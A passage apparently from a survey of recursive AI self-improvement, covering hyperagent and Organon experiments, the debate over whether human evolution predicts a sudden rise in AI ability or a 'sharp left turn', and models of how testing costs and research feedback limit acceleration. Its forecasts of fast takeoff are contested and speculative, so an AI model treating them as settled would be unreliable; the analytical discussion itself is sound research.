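Zhang and colleagues took one hyperagent from each of the five earlier runs and gave it a new task, grading solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. They chose the hyperagents by how much their descendants had improved, giving less credit to improvements that came many generations later. This is close to the idea behind the Huxley–Gödel Machine. They then swapped the two parts separately.

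| Parts taken from the earlier runs | Improvement@50 |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 (0–0.130) |
| Task agent only | 0.100 (0–0.560) |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 (0.550–0.660) |
| Both | 0.630 (0.540–0.630) |

This is the best evidence among these systems that a program improved its way of improving. Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agents, which had never worked on mathematics. Agents from the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing when moved to the new task in the same way.

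Most of the useful changes were ways of keeping records. One hyperagent wrote code to track scores across generations. Another kept notes on why the scores had changed. One note recorded that an edit to the paper-review instructions had gone too far, so that the next version accepted 94% of papers. Both kinds of record are forms of retention, and they helped prevent later edits from repeating a mistake.

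Formatting makes the size of the benefit hard to judge here too. The starting agent scored zero at mathematics grading because its answers had the wrong format, and 50 rounds with the original editor usually failed to fix this. The transferred editors may have been good mainly at noticing such faults, which is a real skill but much easier than improving an agent that already works well. When the researchers started from an existing grading program instead, the system raised that program's accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%.

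More rounds also reduced the advantage. After 200 rounds in which the meta agents could change, the transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and the original one reached 0.610, but the difference was not statistically significant. Experience from earlier tasks saved time but did not clearly lead to better agents in the end.

Zhang and colleagues do not claim self-accelerating improvement, and the transfer experiment could not have shown it because it compares editors from only two stages. Acceleration is a change in the speed of improvement, so testing for it requires editors from at least three stages. If successive editors had improvement@50 scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 on the same starting agent, the gain would grow from 0.1 to 0.2. If the scores were 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, the program would still be getting better at improving, but the gain would shrink from 0.3 to 0.1.

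### Changing the search during a run

The rule for choosing parents stayed fixed in the main experiments with hyperagents. *Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) lets an agent change that rule as well. Like AlphaEvolve, Organon looks for solutions to a given problem, but it can rewrite its own search method during the search. It sets how many candidates to try before it next reviews its progress. After each review, it can change how it picks parents, which programs it keeps, what it stores in memory and how it checks its own changes. It can also undo a change without losing the candidates it has found.

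Ahmed and colleagues compared Organon with OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and EvoX on 21 tasks, using the same main language model and at most 100 candidates per task. Organon had the best score on 17 tasks, tied on one and lost on three. Its strongest results were on ten programming contest problems, where its average score was 20.5% above that of EvoX, the next best system. Some other wins were tiny, such as a saving of 0.0045% on a data transfer problem. Organon lost on two of the three mathematical problems.

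According to records of the runs, Organon detected on one contest problem that major redesigns succeeded only when they started from short programs, which its own rule for keeping high scorers had been deleting. It then protected the best short program. On another problem, a faulty rule kept the five worst candidates instead of the best. Organon found the error and restored a deleted program, which became an ancestor of the final winner. It withdrew at least one of its changes on 12 of the 21 tasks.

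On 14 tasks, at least 70% of the total improvement came after the first change to the search. This is weak evidence that the changes helped, because the first one came after a median of only four candidates out of 100. Best-of-N, which never changes its method, also makes much of its progress after the fourth draw. With normally distributed candidates, the expected best is 1.03 standard deviations above the mean after four draws and 2.51 after 100, so 59% of the gain comes after the fourth draw.

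Measuring what the changes contributed would require running Organon without the ability to make them. Ahmed and colleagues leave such tests, and repeated runs, to future work. They matched the number of candidates but not the total computation, and Organon also used the model to analyse its progress. Organon starts afresh on each problem, so an improvement to its search lasts only one run.

### What stays fixed and which level each system reaches

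None of the three recent systems changes the weights of its language model (the learned numbers that determine what the model does), and none can change the official test that decides whether it succeeds. They differ in how much of the remaining procedure they can edit.

| System | What it can edit | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's tools and way of working | Model weights, tests, choice of parents, the model that reads failures |
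| Hyperagents | All of the above and the procedure that decides on edits | Model weights, tests, choice of parents in the main experiments |
| Organon | Its search, including the choice of parents, and its tools and memory | Model weights, official test, number of candidates |

The Darwin Gödel Machine is clearly at the second level, improvement of the solver. A comparison with a fixed editor suggests that its agents also became better at editing agents, so it partly reaches the third level. But their editing improved only because editing an agent is itself a coding task. The procedure that chose what to improve never changed.

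Hyperagents reach the third level because they improve the process that improves the solver. The system revised its editing procedure, kept the revisions and used them in later rounds. In the exchange of parts, the revised procedure worked better on a new task. This meets the definition of recursive self-improvement, though not in the strong sense of a loop that might continue without limit. The evidence covers only a few tasks and a starting point that was easy to improve.

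Organon is at the third level by design, because it can revise the rules it uses to make later revisions. The results show that it produces good solutions, which is improvement at the first level, but they don't yet show that its earlier revisions made its later ones better.

A fixed model limits the changes the proposer can suggest, and such a system's progress may come more from the next model than from its own edits. A fixed test keeps scores comparable between rounds, but the system learns nothing more once its agents pass it. Some researchers have begun to let the test change too. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which Jiang Zhang and colleagues describe briefly, evaluators and agents evolve together, but each period of the search uses a controlled standard so that progress remains measurable.

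### The threshold hypothesis

All of these systems depend on outside tests, and programs that judge their own work without them often stop improving after a few rounds. In July 2026 Jiang Zhang, Bing Yuan and Qian Zhang suggested that a system must pass a threshold before it can improve itself indefinitely without outside tests. They took the idea from the mathematician John von Neumann, who asked in the 1940s how a machine could build a copy of itself. He thought that machines below a certain complexity could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build machines at least as complex as themselves. To reproduce, such a machine needs a working body and a description of that body. It follows the description to build the new machine, and copies the description for the new machine to use.

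In the proposed version for AI, what matters is whether a system can obtain and use a sufficiently complete description of the part it is improving. The researchers call this introspection and mean by it that the system can simulate its own operation and judge the result. Their proof that such programs can exist uses Kleene's second recursion theorem. For any computable procedure $g$ that takes a program and an input, there is a program $e$ such that

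$$e(x)=g(e,x)\quad\text{for every input }x.$$

A program can work with its own complete text as if it had received that text as input. If $g$ simulates a program and searches for improvements to it, then $e$ applies $g$ to itself.

The theorem shows that a program can inspect itself without contradiction, but not that doing so will lead it to improvements. The researchers accept that the theorem alone does not show whether current language models have crossed the threshold. They judge that from a review of experiments, in which models could monitor and predict some of their own behaviour but showed no sign of complete access to their own workings. A hyperagent, for example, can read all of its own code but not the weights of the model that does most of its reasoning.

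Biology suggests that introspection isn't necessary for lasting improvement when an outside test selects the changes. A bacterium carries a description of itself in its DNA and copies it, as von Neumann's machine would, but it doesn't simulate a mutation before trying it. Lenski's bacterial populations were still gaining fitness after 60,000 generations. The hypothesis is therefore plausible only for systems that have to improve without an outside test, and the researchers limit their formal claim to those systems.

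Even there, self-improving programs that stall are weak evidence for a threshold. A search can also stop because it has used up the easy improvements or because its evaluator is too noisy to detect the remaining ones. The researchers have no single measure of complexity that would show how far a system is from the threshold. One could still test the idea by giving otherwise identical systems access to different amounts of their own description. If there is a threshold, small increases in access should make little difference until one of them allows improvement to continue much longer.

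## The argument from human evolution to a sudden rise in AI ability

No experiment has yet shown that a self-editing program improves faster as it gets better, so writers who expect a sudden rise in AI ability often point to human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived only a few million years ago, and humans have since walked on the Moon. These writers argue that if a process as crude as natural selection produced such a large gain so quickly, engineers might see a similar gain once their programs reach the right level.

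### Yudkowsky's premises and figures

Yudkowsky worked out this argument in detail in 2013. His discussion is long and has many side branches, but the main line comes down to this:

1. The brains of human ancestors changed modestly, and quickly by evolutionary standards.
2. Human abilities nevertheless grew enormously.
3. Natural selection is a weak designer, and its pressure on intelligence was roughly steady during this time.
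4. The returns on better minds, meaning the ability gained from a given amount of further improvement work, therefore did not fall steeply.
5. Engineers who build minds face a similar curve of difficulty, or an easier one.
6. An AI that reaches roughly the level of early humans could therefore go far beyond it in a short time.

Yudkowsky expects an AI to gain even more than humans did, because people could never use their discoveries to enlarge or speed up their own brains.

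He estimates that the human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and that this growth took five million years. It took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early upright relative of humans, to *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million to get to *Homo sapiens*. At a steady rate, the brain would have grown by 1% every 36,000 years. That is slow compared with human history, but five million years is less than 1% of the time since the Cambrian explosion, when most major groups of animals first appear as fossils. The brain's overall anatomy changed little.

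These figures count against the view that each equal step in ability needs many times more computing power than the last. If every step needed ten times as much, a brain four times as large would have gained only about 0.6 of a step. Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees comes from better algorithms (the way the brain processes information) rather than size, but even those algorithms did not need a brain a hundred times as large.

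### What the growth of the brain implies

Yudkowsky also argues from the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. Suppose a mutation allows the same thinking on 19%. If more thinking would bring little benefit, selection should favor a smaller brain, leaving more energy for other uses such as fighting disease. Instead, brains grew while their algorithms improved. Yudkowsky concludes that better algorithms must have made extra brain tissue more valuable. This resembles the Jevons paradox in economics, in which people may spend more on lighting after lamps become more efficient because they use so much more light.

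The inference is sound for reproductive success but weaker for thinking. A larger brain has to improve thinking, and better thinking has to produce more offspring, but selection responds only to the combined effect. If people chose partners for their wit, for example, a slight lead over rivals might bring many more children without making anyone much better at solving problems. Yudkowsky accepts that sexual selection could inflate the benefit in this way, and that an AI working on protein folding would get no such bonus. Brains could therefore have kept growing even as each increase in size improved thinking less.

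The growth in brain size also seems to have stopped. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans. Difficult births might explain why human heads did not keep growing, but Yudkowsky notes that some people have larger-than-average heads and their mothers survive. Among people alive today, brain size correlates at about 0.3 with measured IQ, so it accounts for only about 9% of the variation. Childhood nutrition or disease could have affected both brain size and IQ. We can't tell from this evidence how much a larger brain would add if its algorithms stayed the same.

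### Whether the pressure was steady

Yudkowsky's main evidence against falling returns is that human evolution did not slow down. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the one before it. He acknowledges that these are just named points in the fossil record, with no guarantee that the two steps were equally large. He also needs to know how strongly selection favoured intelligence in each period. If ability rises by $\Delta A$ over a time $T$ under selection of average strength $S$, the return on selection is

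$$R=\frac{\Delta A}{S\,T}.$$

Suppose the two steps were equally large. If selection for intelligence stayed constant, the return was about 1.8 times as high in the second period, because the step took 1.8 million years instead of 3.2 million. If selection doubled, the return fell by 11%, and if it became ten times as strong, the return fell by 82%. The same fossils fit all three cases, so dates and brain sizes alone cannot show whether returns fell.

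Yudkowsky thinks the pressure almost certainly rose, perhaps by a lot, because hominids competed more on brains as they found more uses for them. But he argues that returns cannot have fallen far, or evolution would have nearly stopped. A mutation with a small advantage $s$ has only Haldane's $2s$ chance of spreading, and if it does spread, it takes about $2\ln N/s$ generations to do so through a population of $N$. In a population of 500,000, reducing the advantage from 3% to 0.3% lowers the chance from 6% to 0.6% and raises the time from 875 to 8,750 generations.

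But this sets a minimum only on a mutation's reproductive advantage. If each mutation improves thinking a tenth as much, but each unit of improvement brings ten times as many extra offspring, $s$ stays the same. Yudkowsky considers this sort of compensation far-fetched, but it would have occurred if competition increasingly depended on intelligence, because the same improvement in thinking would then have brought more offspring.

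He also argues that if later improvements had been much harder, other species should have been catching up. Chimpanzees should have had time to develop simple speech while hominids slowly turned theirs into full grammar. He compares this with poison, which millions of species use without one of them pulling far ahead. But chimpanzees would have caught up only if selection had favoured speech in them.

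### Christiano's reply

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that chimpanzees were not mainly under selection for technology, science or the accumulation of culture, so a few simple changes might make them much better at all three. In his view, evolution missed these changes because chimpanzees had little use for them, not because the changes were hard to find. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes his argument at length and calls it the changing selection pressures argument.

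A breeder might select dogs for speed for a hundred years and then start selecting for tracking by scent. Tracking may improve rapidly at first because the easy gains remain. Someone who looked only at tracking ability over the whole period would see a sudden leap at the end. A breeder who had selected for tracking from the start would have made the same gains earlier and more gradually.

Christiano thinks that because AI developers want useful systems all along, they should find simple, valuable changes early, and usefulness should rise fairly smoothly. He adds that humans outperform chimpanzees by much less at the tasks chimpanzees evolved to do than at building technology.

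This is a strong objection to treating the human leap as a forecast, but it has two limits. First, developers do not always train directly for what they want. Language models are initially trained to predict text, and their usefulness for research is at first partly a by-product, so some abilities could still rise quickly when developers begin to train for them. Second, aiming at a goal doesn't guarantee smooth progress. In Lenski's experiment, the ability to eat citrate would have given bacteria an advantage from the first day, but none evolved it for about 31,500 generations.

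Christiano's argument is also compatible with good improvements to minds being easy to make. If small changes to a chimpanzee brain could make science possible, those changes had huge benefits. But he argues that a process searching for such changes would probably have found them one at a time.

### What accumulated knowledge contributed

A person raised without language or teaching could not build a rocket, so the Moon landing is a poor measure of what a single brain can do. There are also far more people than chimpanzees, and people share what they learn. Better brains explain less of the difference between human and chimpanzee achievements if numbers and communication explain more of it.

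A simple model shows how much the sharing of knowledge can matter. Let $K_t$ be the knowledge of generation $t$, $r$ the share that it passes on, and $d$ what each generation discovers for itself:

$$K_{t+1}=r\,K_t+d.$$

If nobody passes anything on, each generation has only its own discoveries, $d$. If each generation passes on half of what it knows, knowledge levels off at $2d$. It levels off at $10d$ if 90% is passed on and at $100d$ if 99% is, and it grows without limit if nothing is lost. Brains are equally good in all these cases, since $d$ stays the same. A small improvement in teaching can therefore greatly increase what a population knows, but only when people already pass on most of their knowledge.

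*Refining the Evolutionary Analogy to AI* (berglund, 2020) uses the cultural account to object to the forecast. People came to dominate the planet because cultural evolution took over from biological evolution as their main way of improving, not because individuals became slightly cleverer. For AI to follow the same course, its way of improving would have to change too. Recursive self-improvement or very fast coordination between AI systems might be such a change. The forecast then depends on evidence that these changes will happen, and human evolution provides little of it.

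Yudkowsky had considered a similar objection in 2013, that if the ability to accumulate knowledge is a threshold humans have already crossed, nobody can gain by crossing it again. He replied that humans may have barely crossed it. Every scientist spends years learning what others already know, whereas a trained AI can be copied with its knowledge intact. He also asked why printing seemed to bring larger gains than writing or speech if the decisive threshold came earlier.

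Removing the losses that remain would not necessarily have as large an effect as culture did. If someone studies for 25 years and then works for 40, copying the trained mind would turn all 65 years into working years, a gain of about 60%. Copying the best scientist thousands of times would add much more, though the copies might often have the same ideas. Yudkowsky's reply shows that further gains are possible, but we can't infer their size from the size of the human leap.

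He has a better answer to a related claim that humans have crossed a final threshold of general intelligence and can now understand anything. He points out that many people try to learn linear algebra and fail. They could in principle carry out every step of a smarter person's reasoning on paper, but that would not make them understand it.

### Pope's argument about lost learning

Quintin Pope turned the cultural account into a more specific objection. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden spread of AI abilities to many new areas, which some writers fear will make existing safety methods fail. In Pope (2023), *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the argument runs as follows:

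1. Animals learn much faster than their species evolve. If a brain makes two updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years, while selection changes the genes once.
2. In most species, death wipes out what an animal has learned.
3. Human culture saves part of it. If only one part in 10,000 lasts, culture still advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.
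4. The human leap therefore came from removing an enormous loss, while individual brains had been improving smoothly.
5. AI training has no such loss to remove. Each training step changes the model's weights, and the next step builds on the result.
6. The human leap is therefore no evidence that AI abilities will rise suddenly.

AI training would resemble evolution only if a developer let a system learn for billions of steps, deleted nearly everything it had learned, changed its design slightly and started again. Pope points out that this would waste almost all the computing power. Developers do train new models from scratch, but each leading model uses much more computation than the last. If each uses ten times as much, all the earlier models together used about 11% of what the newest one needs, so reusing all of that work could not produce a billionfold gain.

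Pope's figure of 100,000 compares numbers of updates, but a change to a brain is not the same amount of progress as a change to a population's genes. Selection can act on thousands of genes at once, while many of the updates in a child's brain only reflect learning what every other child learns. Culture is clearly faster than genetic evolution, but Pope's calculation can't show by how much.

Pope does not rule out a fast rise in AI ability. AI systems could speed up AI research or collect new training data for themselves much faster than people can. He expects either to have a smaller relative effect than culture had, and thinks researchers can study both in existing systems without using evolution as a guide.

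### Kulveit and Mowshowitz on what the comparison can show

Jan Kulveit, who also works on AI safety, replied that animals were already passing on more than their genes. Parents teach their young, young animals imitate adults, and beavers leave dams behind. In parts of a monkey's brain, about 10% of neurons respond both when the monkey acts and when it sees another perform the same action, which Kulveit takes as a sign of a large capacity for imitation. If passing on knowledge was so valuable and the means already existed, it is strange that only humans made so much use of them.

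Kulveit suggests that culture may have been a second evolutionary process. Once people copied each idea more than once on average, ideas could spread and improve through selection among them. This process could then lead to the discovery of fire, symbols and the division of labour. Nobody knows whether the crucial change was a greater ability to pass on knowledge or a particular idea that made the rest possible. If a particular idea or a threshold was crucial, AI systems might also encounter one.

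The examples from animals only partly refute Pope. In the model above, a species that passes on half of its knowledge has only twice as much as one that passes on none, so imitation can be common among animals without producing anything like science. But this means that culture raised transmission past the point where knowledge began to accumulate, rather than simply ending a total loss of knowledge between generations, as in Pope's explanation. We cannot rule out a similar point ahead for AI.

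Kulveit also disputes the claim that AI systems have no loss of learning to remove. If someone explains a new idea to a language model and then opens a new conversation, the model normally no longer knows it. Training preserves what the model learns from its data, but the model does not automatically learn from its own later work. Hyperagents partly avoided this problem by reusing notes and editing methods on a new task. This saved time but did not cause a leap in ability, though the experiment was small and the model's weights never changed.

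Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objects to Pope's inference on general grounds. He argues that understanding why something happened once doesn't make it irrelevant to every other case. If human abilities had risen gradually over millions of years, people would surely expect AI to improve more gradually too, so the actual history must count as some evidence for a sudden rise. He also notes that AI systems that do research and produce training data for their successors resemble people teaching their children.

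Suppose someone gives a sudden rise in AI ability a 20% probability. If the human leap is 1.5 times as likely in a world where such a rise will happen as in one where it won't, the probability goes up to 27% by Bayes' rule. If culture would have produced the leap equally often in both worlds, the probability stays at 20%. Mowshowitz is right that Pope needs a very complete explanation to reduce the evidence to zero, but a good partial explanation can make it weak.

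Direct evidence can also outweigh a loose comparison. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* points out that most wars have fewer than a million casualties, but that this is nearly useless for estimating casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine, because there is evidence about that war itself. Likewise, human evolution mattered more to AI forecasts when there were no self-improving programs to test.

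### Whether engineers face the same curve

Engineers might face diminishing returns even if evolution did not. Yudkowsky argues that each step should be no harder for engineers than it was for evolution, because engineers can plan ahead. For example, evolution has rarely produced a freely rotating wheel because half a wheel is of little use, but an engineer can imagine the whole wheel before building it.

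This limits how hard each step can be, but not how the steps compare. Suppose evolution needed 100 units of effort to reach *Homo erectus* and 10 more to reach *Homo sapiens*, while engineers need 5 for the first step and 6 for the second. Both steps are easier for engineers than for evolution, but engineers find the second harder than the first. Yudkowsky considers a similar case, in which engineers take 80 years to match *Homo erectus* and another 90 to match *Homo sapiens*. He admits that this is possible but says it would astonish him, because the two species share nearly all their brain design.

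That is less surprising given that engineers are not building brains in the order evolution did. Language models learned to write programs from human text without first acquiring the physical skills of a mouse. They have no clear equivalent of the *Homo erectus* stage, so nobody can say when the short last step should begin. Yudkowsky allows for this, noting that a program may match an ability without the brain design that produced it in animals.

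### A planet where intelligence had to evolve

Using our own planet as evidence also poses a problem. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines the argument that since blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers can probably do so too. It compares the possibility that most planets with life develop human-level intelligence with the possibility that only one in $10^{1000}$ does. Anyone able to ask the question will be on a planet where intelligence evolved, however rare such planets are. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

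How much we can learn from human evolution despite this selection effect depends on an unsettled question about probability. Suppose a fair coin is flipped, and ten people wake up in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You wake up in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of the people who exist. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1% are after tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. Under the self-indication assumption, you also favour possibilities with more observers like you. This makes tails a hundred times more likely before you see your room number, and seeing it brings the odds back to even.

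Under self-sampling, the fact that humans evolved is not evidence for either kind of universe, since every evolved civilization would observe the same thing. Self-indication favours, by a factor of about $10^{1000}$, the one where intelligence is common. Shulman and Bostrom note that some will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence.

Under self-sampling, other species can provide evidence about how easily intelligence evolves, because human observers could have existed without them. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses evolved good memories and the ability to use tools separately from humans, as did crows and elephants. This suggests that complex learning can evolve from a simple nervous system without extraordinary luck. But the simple nervous system may itself have required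 such luck, and no other lineage has independently reached human-level intelligence.

The timing of events in evolution helps with that last step. Imagine two locks, one that takes a lockpicker up to 200 hours and one that takes up to 20, with every time in each range equally likely. In the rare cases where he opens both within two hours in total, each takes 40 minutes on average, so the times can't be used to tell which lock was harder. Similarly, if evolution had to get through several steps that would each normally take longer than the time available on a planet, those steps should be spread across evolution's history on the planets where it succeeded.

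Five million years is too short to fit this pattern well. With five such steps in the Earth's 4.5 billion years, the chance that a particular one took less than five million years is only about 0.6%. Yudkowsky therefore concludes that this kind of luck is more likely to have occurred much earlier, perhaps in the origin of life or of complex cells. Observation selection is a serious objection to the claim that intelligence evolves easily from nothing, but a much weaker one to the claim that evolution passed quickly from chimpanzee-like minds to human ones.

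### How much computation evolution used

If intelligence is not too rare, engineers could in principle produce it by imitating evolution on a computer. To estimate the computing power this would require, Shulman and Bostrom assumed $10^{19}$ insects with $10^5$ neurons each and multiplied by ten to include other animals, which gives $10^{25}$ neurons. Simulating these for a billion years of evolution within one year would take between $10^{31}$ and $10^{44}$ operations per second, depending on how detailed the neurons are. Calculated from their own inputs, the lower end is nearer $10^{34}$. The fastest computer in 2012 could perform about $10^{16}$ operations per second.

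Engineers simulating evolution could save much of the computation by selecting only for intelligence and avoiding mutations known to be lethal. This might reduce the computation by a factor of $10^5$ or $10^{25}$, and Shulman and Bostrom found no basis for choosing between the two figures. Simulating a realistic environment for the animals could add greatly to the total computation.

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) uses evolution's total computation as one of several reference points for forecasting transformative AI (TAI). Epoch AI explains that her framework treats computation as a key bottleneck to progress. She estimated that evolution used about $10^{41}$ operations, close to what Shulman and Bostrom's inputs give with the simplest neuron model. She put more weight on estimates of the computation needed to train a neural network about as powerful as a brain.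 The medians of those estimates ranged from roughly $10^{31}$ to $10^{38}$ operations, depending on how long a task lasts before the network can learn from the result.

These estimates are now mainly of historical interest. A million chips, each performing $10^{15}$ operations per second for a year, would carry out about $3\times10^{28}$ operations. That is a generous estimate of the computation used to train one model, and Cotra's figure for evolution is about three trillion times larger. Yet language models already propose programs that improve on known results in mathematics, so engineers evidently did not need to repeat evolution to reach such abilities.

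This doesn't show that Cotra overestimated how much computation evolution used, because finding a route that needs less computation doesn't tell us how much the original route took. It also doesn't show how much computation an AI with the full range of human abilities would need. Language models learn from text written by people, whose brains evolution built and whose culture had already selected much of what they wrote. The computation used to train a model doesn't include that earlier biological and cultural selection.

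### How each premise stands

The brain did change modestly in a short time by evolutionary standards, at least in size and overall anatomy. How much its algorithms changed is unknown, and Yudkowsky thinks they mattered more than size. Human abilities also grew enormously, but much more in societies than in individual brains, and the argument depends on the growth in individual brains.

The argument's weakest premise is that selection for intelligence stayed steady. Yudkowsky himself thinks the pressure rose, and without knowing by how much, nobody can tell from the fossils whether returns on better minds were rising or falling. The evidence does rule out returns falling so steeply that every small gain would have needed a vastly larger brain.

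Judging by language models, engineers can probably reach many abilities with fewer resources than evolution used. But they are following a different path, so they cannot use the short evolutionary distance from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* to predict how far apart two levels of AI will be.

The argument gives some reason to doubt that AI progress must stall near the human level, but only weak support for a sudden rise. A stronger case would require knowing whether AI systems can remove a bottleneck as severe as the loss of knowledge between generations, and how quickly they could test and use the improvements they find.

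## How the cost of testing limits the speed of improvement

A language model can write a program in seconds, but testing it may take much longer. Some of AlphaEvolve's tests run for hours on many machines. If testing stays slow, writing candidate programs faster speeds up the search only a little. The pace of self-improvement therefore depends on how much of the work is testing, and on whether AI can make the tests faster or reduce the number needed.

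### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation helps only as much as the other parts allow. If a part takes a share $p$ of the original time and becomes $k$ times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

$$S=\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/k}.$$

Suppose a search takes 100 hours, 80 for generating candidates and 20 for testing them. If generation becomes 50 times faster, it takes 1.6 hours and the whole search takes 21.6, so the search is 4.6 times faster. If generation had originally taken 50 of the 100 hours, the same improvement would make the search only about twice as fast. Even if generation were instant, the time spent on testing would limit the speedup to five times in the first case and two times in the second.

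Testing now takes 20 of the 21.6 hours in the first search. Doubling the speed of generation again would save less than an hour, while doubling the speed of testing would save ten.

The limit set by Amdahl's law holds if the search still needs the same number of tests. A better proposer can get around this limit by finding each improvement with fewer tests. Running tests in parallel on more machines can also help, but a round that builds on earlier results can't start until those results are in.

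Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that human code review became a bottleneck at the company, which develops the Claude models. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, and the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

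### A game that scores itself

Self-improvement can be fast in fields where testing takes very little time or money. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go from its rules alone by playing against itself. A neural network estimated which moves were promising and who would win. A search used these estimates to look several moves ahead, and usually chose better moves than the network alone. The system then trained the network to match the search's choices and predict the winner. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to none against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

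The rules of Go give an exact result for every finished game with almost no computation, and the system could play about 19 games a second. This speed helped because a win or loss gives at most one bit of information, a limit like the one on Dawkins's program. If each game had needed a one-hour experiment, a thousand laboratories working day and night would have taken nearly seven months to run the same number.

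New ideas in AI research are rarely cheap to test. A training method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers have to pay for larger experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

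### A model trained on its own output

AlphaGo Zero generated all its own training games. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) explain in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* why this doesn't imply that a language model could improve just by training on its own text.

Let $Q$ be the distribution of the old model's outputs and $R$ that of its successor. If the successor trains only to reproduce the old model's outputs, its average loss is

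$$\mathrm{E}_{x\sim Q}[-\log R(x)]=H(Q)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,R).$$

The first term is the entropy of the old model's outputs, which does not depend on the successor. The second measures how far the successor departs from the old model and is zero only when the two are identical, so the best possible successor is an exact copy. If the old model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, so will the copy.

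This matches the replicator equation when all types have the same fitness. If a checker discards half of the wrong answers before training, right answers have a fitness of 1 and wrong ones 0.5. The checker alone raises the share of right answers from 70% to 82% after one round and 90% after two.

When a generation is copied from a limited number of samples, the copy is inexact, but its errors don't tend toward improvement. In a simple model where each generation consists of $N$ random samples from the last, the chance that two outputs differ is multiplied on average by $1-1/N$ each round. With 100 samples a round, this measure of diversity halves in about 69 rounds. Biologists call the same process genetic drift.

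Data from the world can correct the errors even if each round contains little of it. Suppose a share $\alpha_t$ of the training data in round $t$ comes from the world and the rest from the current model. The fraction of the original error that remains is the product of the factors $1-\alpha_t$. If the share from the world falls as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1% of the error remains after 99 rounds, even though just 1% of the data in the last round came from the world. If the share falls faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, about half of the error always remains. Zenil and colleagues therefore reject the stronger claim that the share of data from the world must stay above some minimum.

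This argument does not apply when something other than the model's own output determines success, such as the rules of Go, a proof checker, a program's measured running time or the result of an experiment. A system with such a test can generate nearly all its own data and still improve.

A model can also select answers by its own standard, such as how well they agree with each other. Suppose it answers a yes-or-no question 11 times and trains its successor on the majority answer. The majority is right 75% of the time if each answer has a 60% chance of being right, but only 25% of the time if each has a 40% chance. Selecting by agreement can therefore reinforce the model's usual mistakes as well as what it tends to get right.

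The paper's subtitle states that self-improvement and the Singularity are "not near" without symbolic model synthesis. The researchers use this term for building and testing explicit structures such as programs, equations and causal models, which they allow a neural network could do. FunSearch and hyperagents already write and test programs, so the argument is little help in judging how near self-improvement is. It does explain why such systems need an evaluator. A fixed evaluator is enough for Go, but a system that keeps taking on new kinds of problem also needs new ways to recognise success.

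### When feedback becomes acceleration

Even with a good evaluator, AI that contributes to AI research does not necessarily make progress speed up. Cunningham and colleagues show why with a model that the economist Charles Jones developed in 1995 for innovation in general. Let $A$ be AI ability, measured here by the efficiency of its algorithms. If a new method halves the computation needed to train a model to a given level, $A$ doubles. With research effort $R$, the growth rate is

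$$g=\frac{\dot A}{A}\;\propto\;\frac{R^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much more progress comes from more effort, and $\beta$ measures how quickly further improvements become harder. If effort stays constant and $\beta$ is positive, growth slows as $A$ rises.

If AI does the research and effort grows in proportion to $A$, the growth rate is proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$, and progress accelerates by itself if $\lambda/\beta$ exceeds 1. With $\beta=1$, each doubling of ability raises the growth rate by 41% if $\lambda=1.5$ and lowers it by 29% if $\lambda=0.5$.

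Research also needs experiments, and the computing power for them may not grow with $A$. If $E$ is the amount of experimentation, we can write effort as

$$R=A^{a}E^{1-a}.$$

With $E$ fixed, growth accelerates only if $a\lambda/\beta$ exceeds 1. A ratio $\lambda/\beta$ of 1.5 would be enough for acceleration if ability were the only input, but if $a=0.6$, then $a\lambda/\beta$ is 0.9 and growth slows.

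If the product falls just short of the threshold, progress continues but gradually slows. With $\beta=1$, a product of 0.9 means that the growth rate falls by about 7% each time ability doubles. After ten doublings, when ability is about a thousand times higher, the growth rate is still half of what it was. With a product of 1.1, it would have doubled. It can therefore be hard to tell for a long time whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

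*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar condition by comparing the strength of the feedback with the rate at which progress gets harder. Like Yudkowsky's $k$, its "reproduction number" must exceed 1 for small improvements to build on one another. A system can cross this threshold before anyone notices an acceleration. Progress can also be rapid below the threshold, for example because companies spend more.

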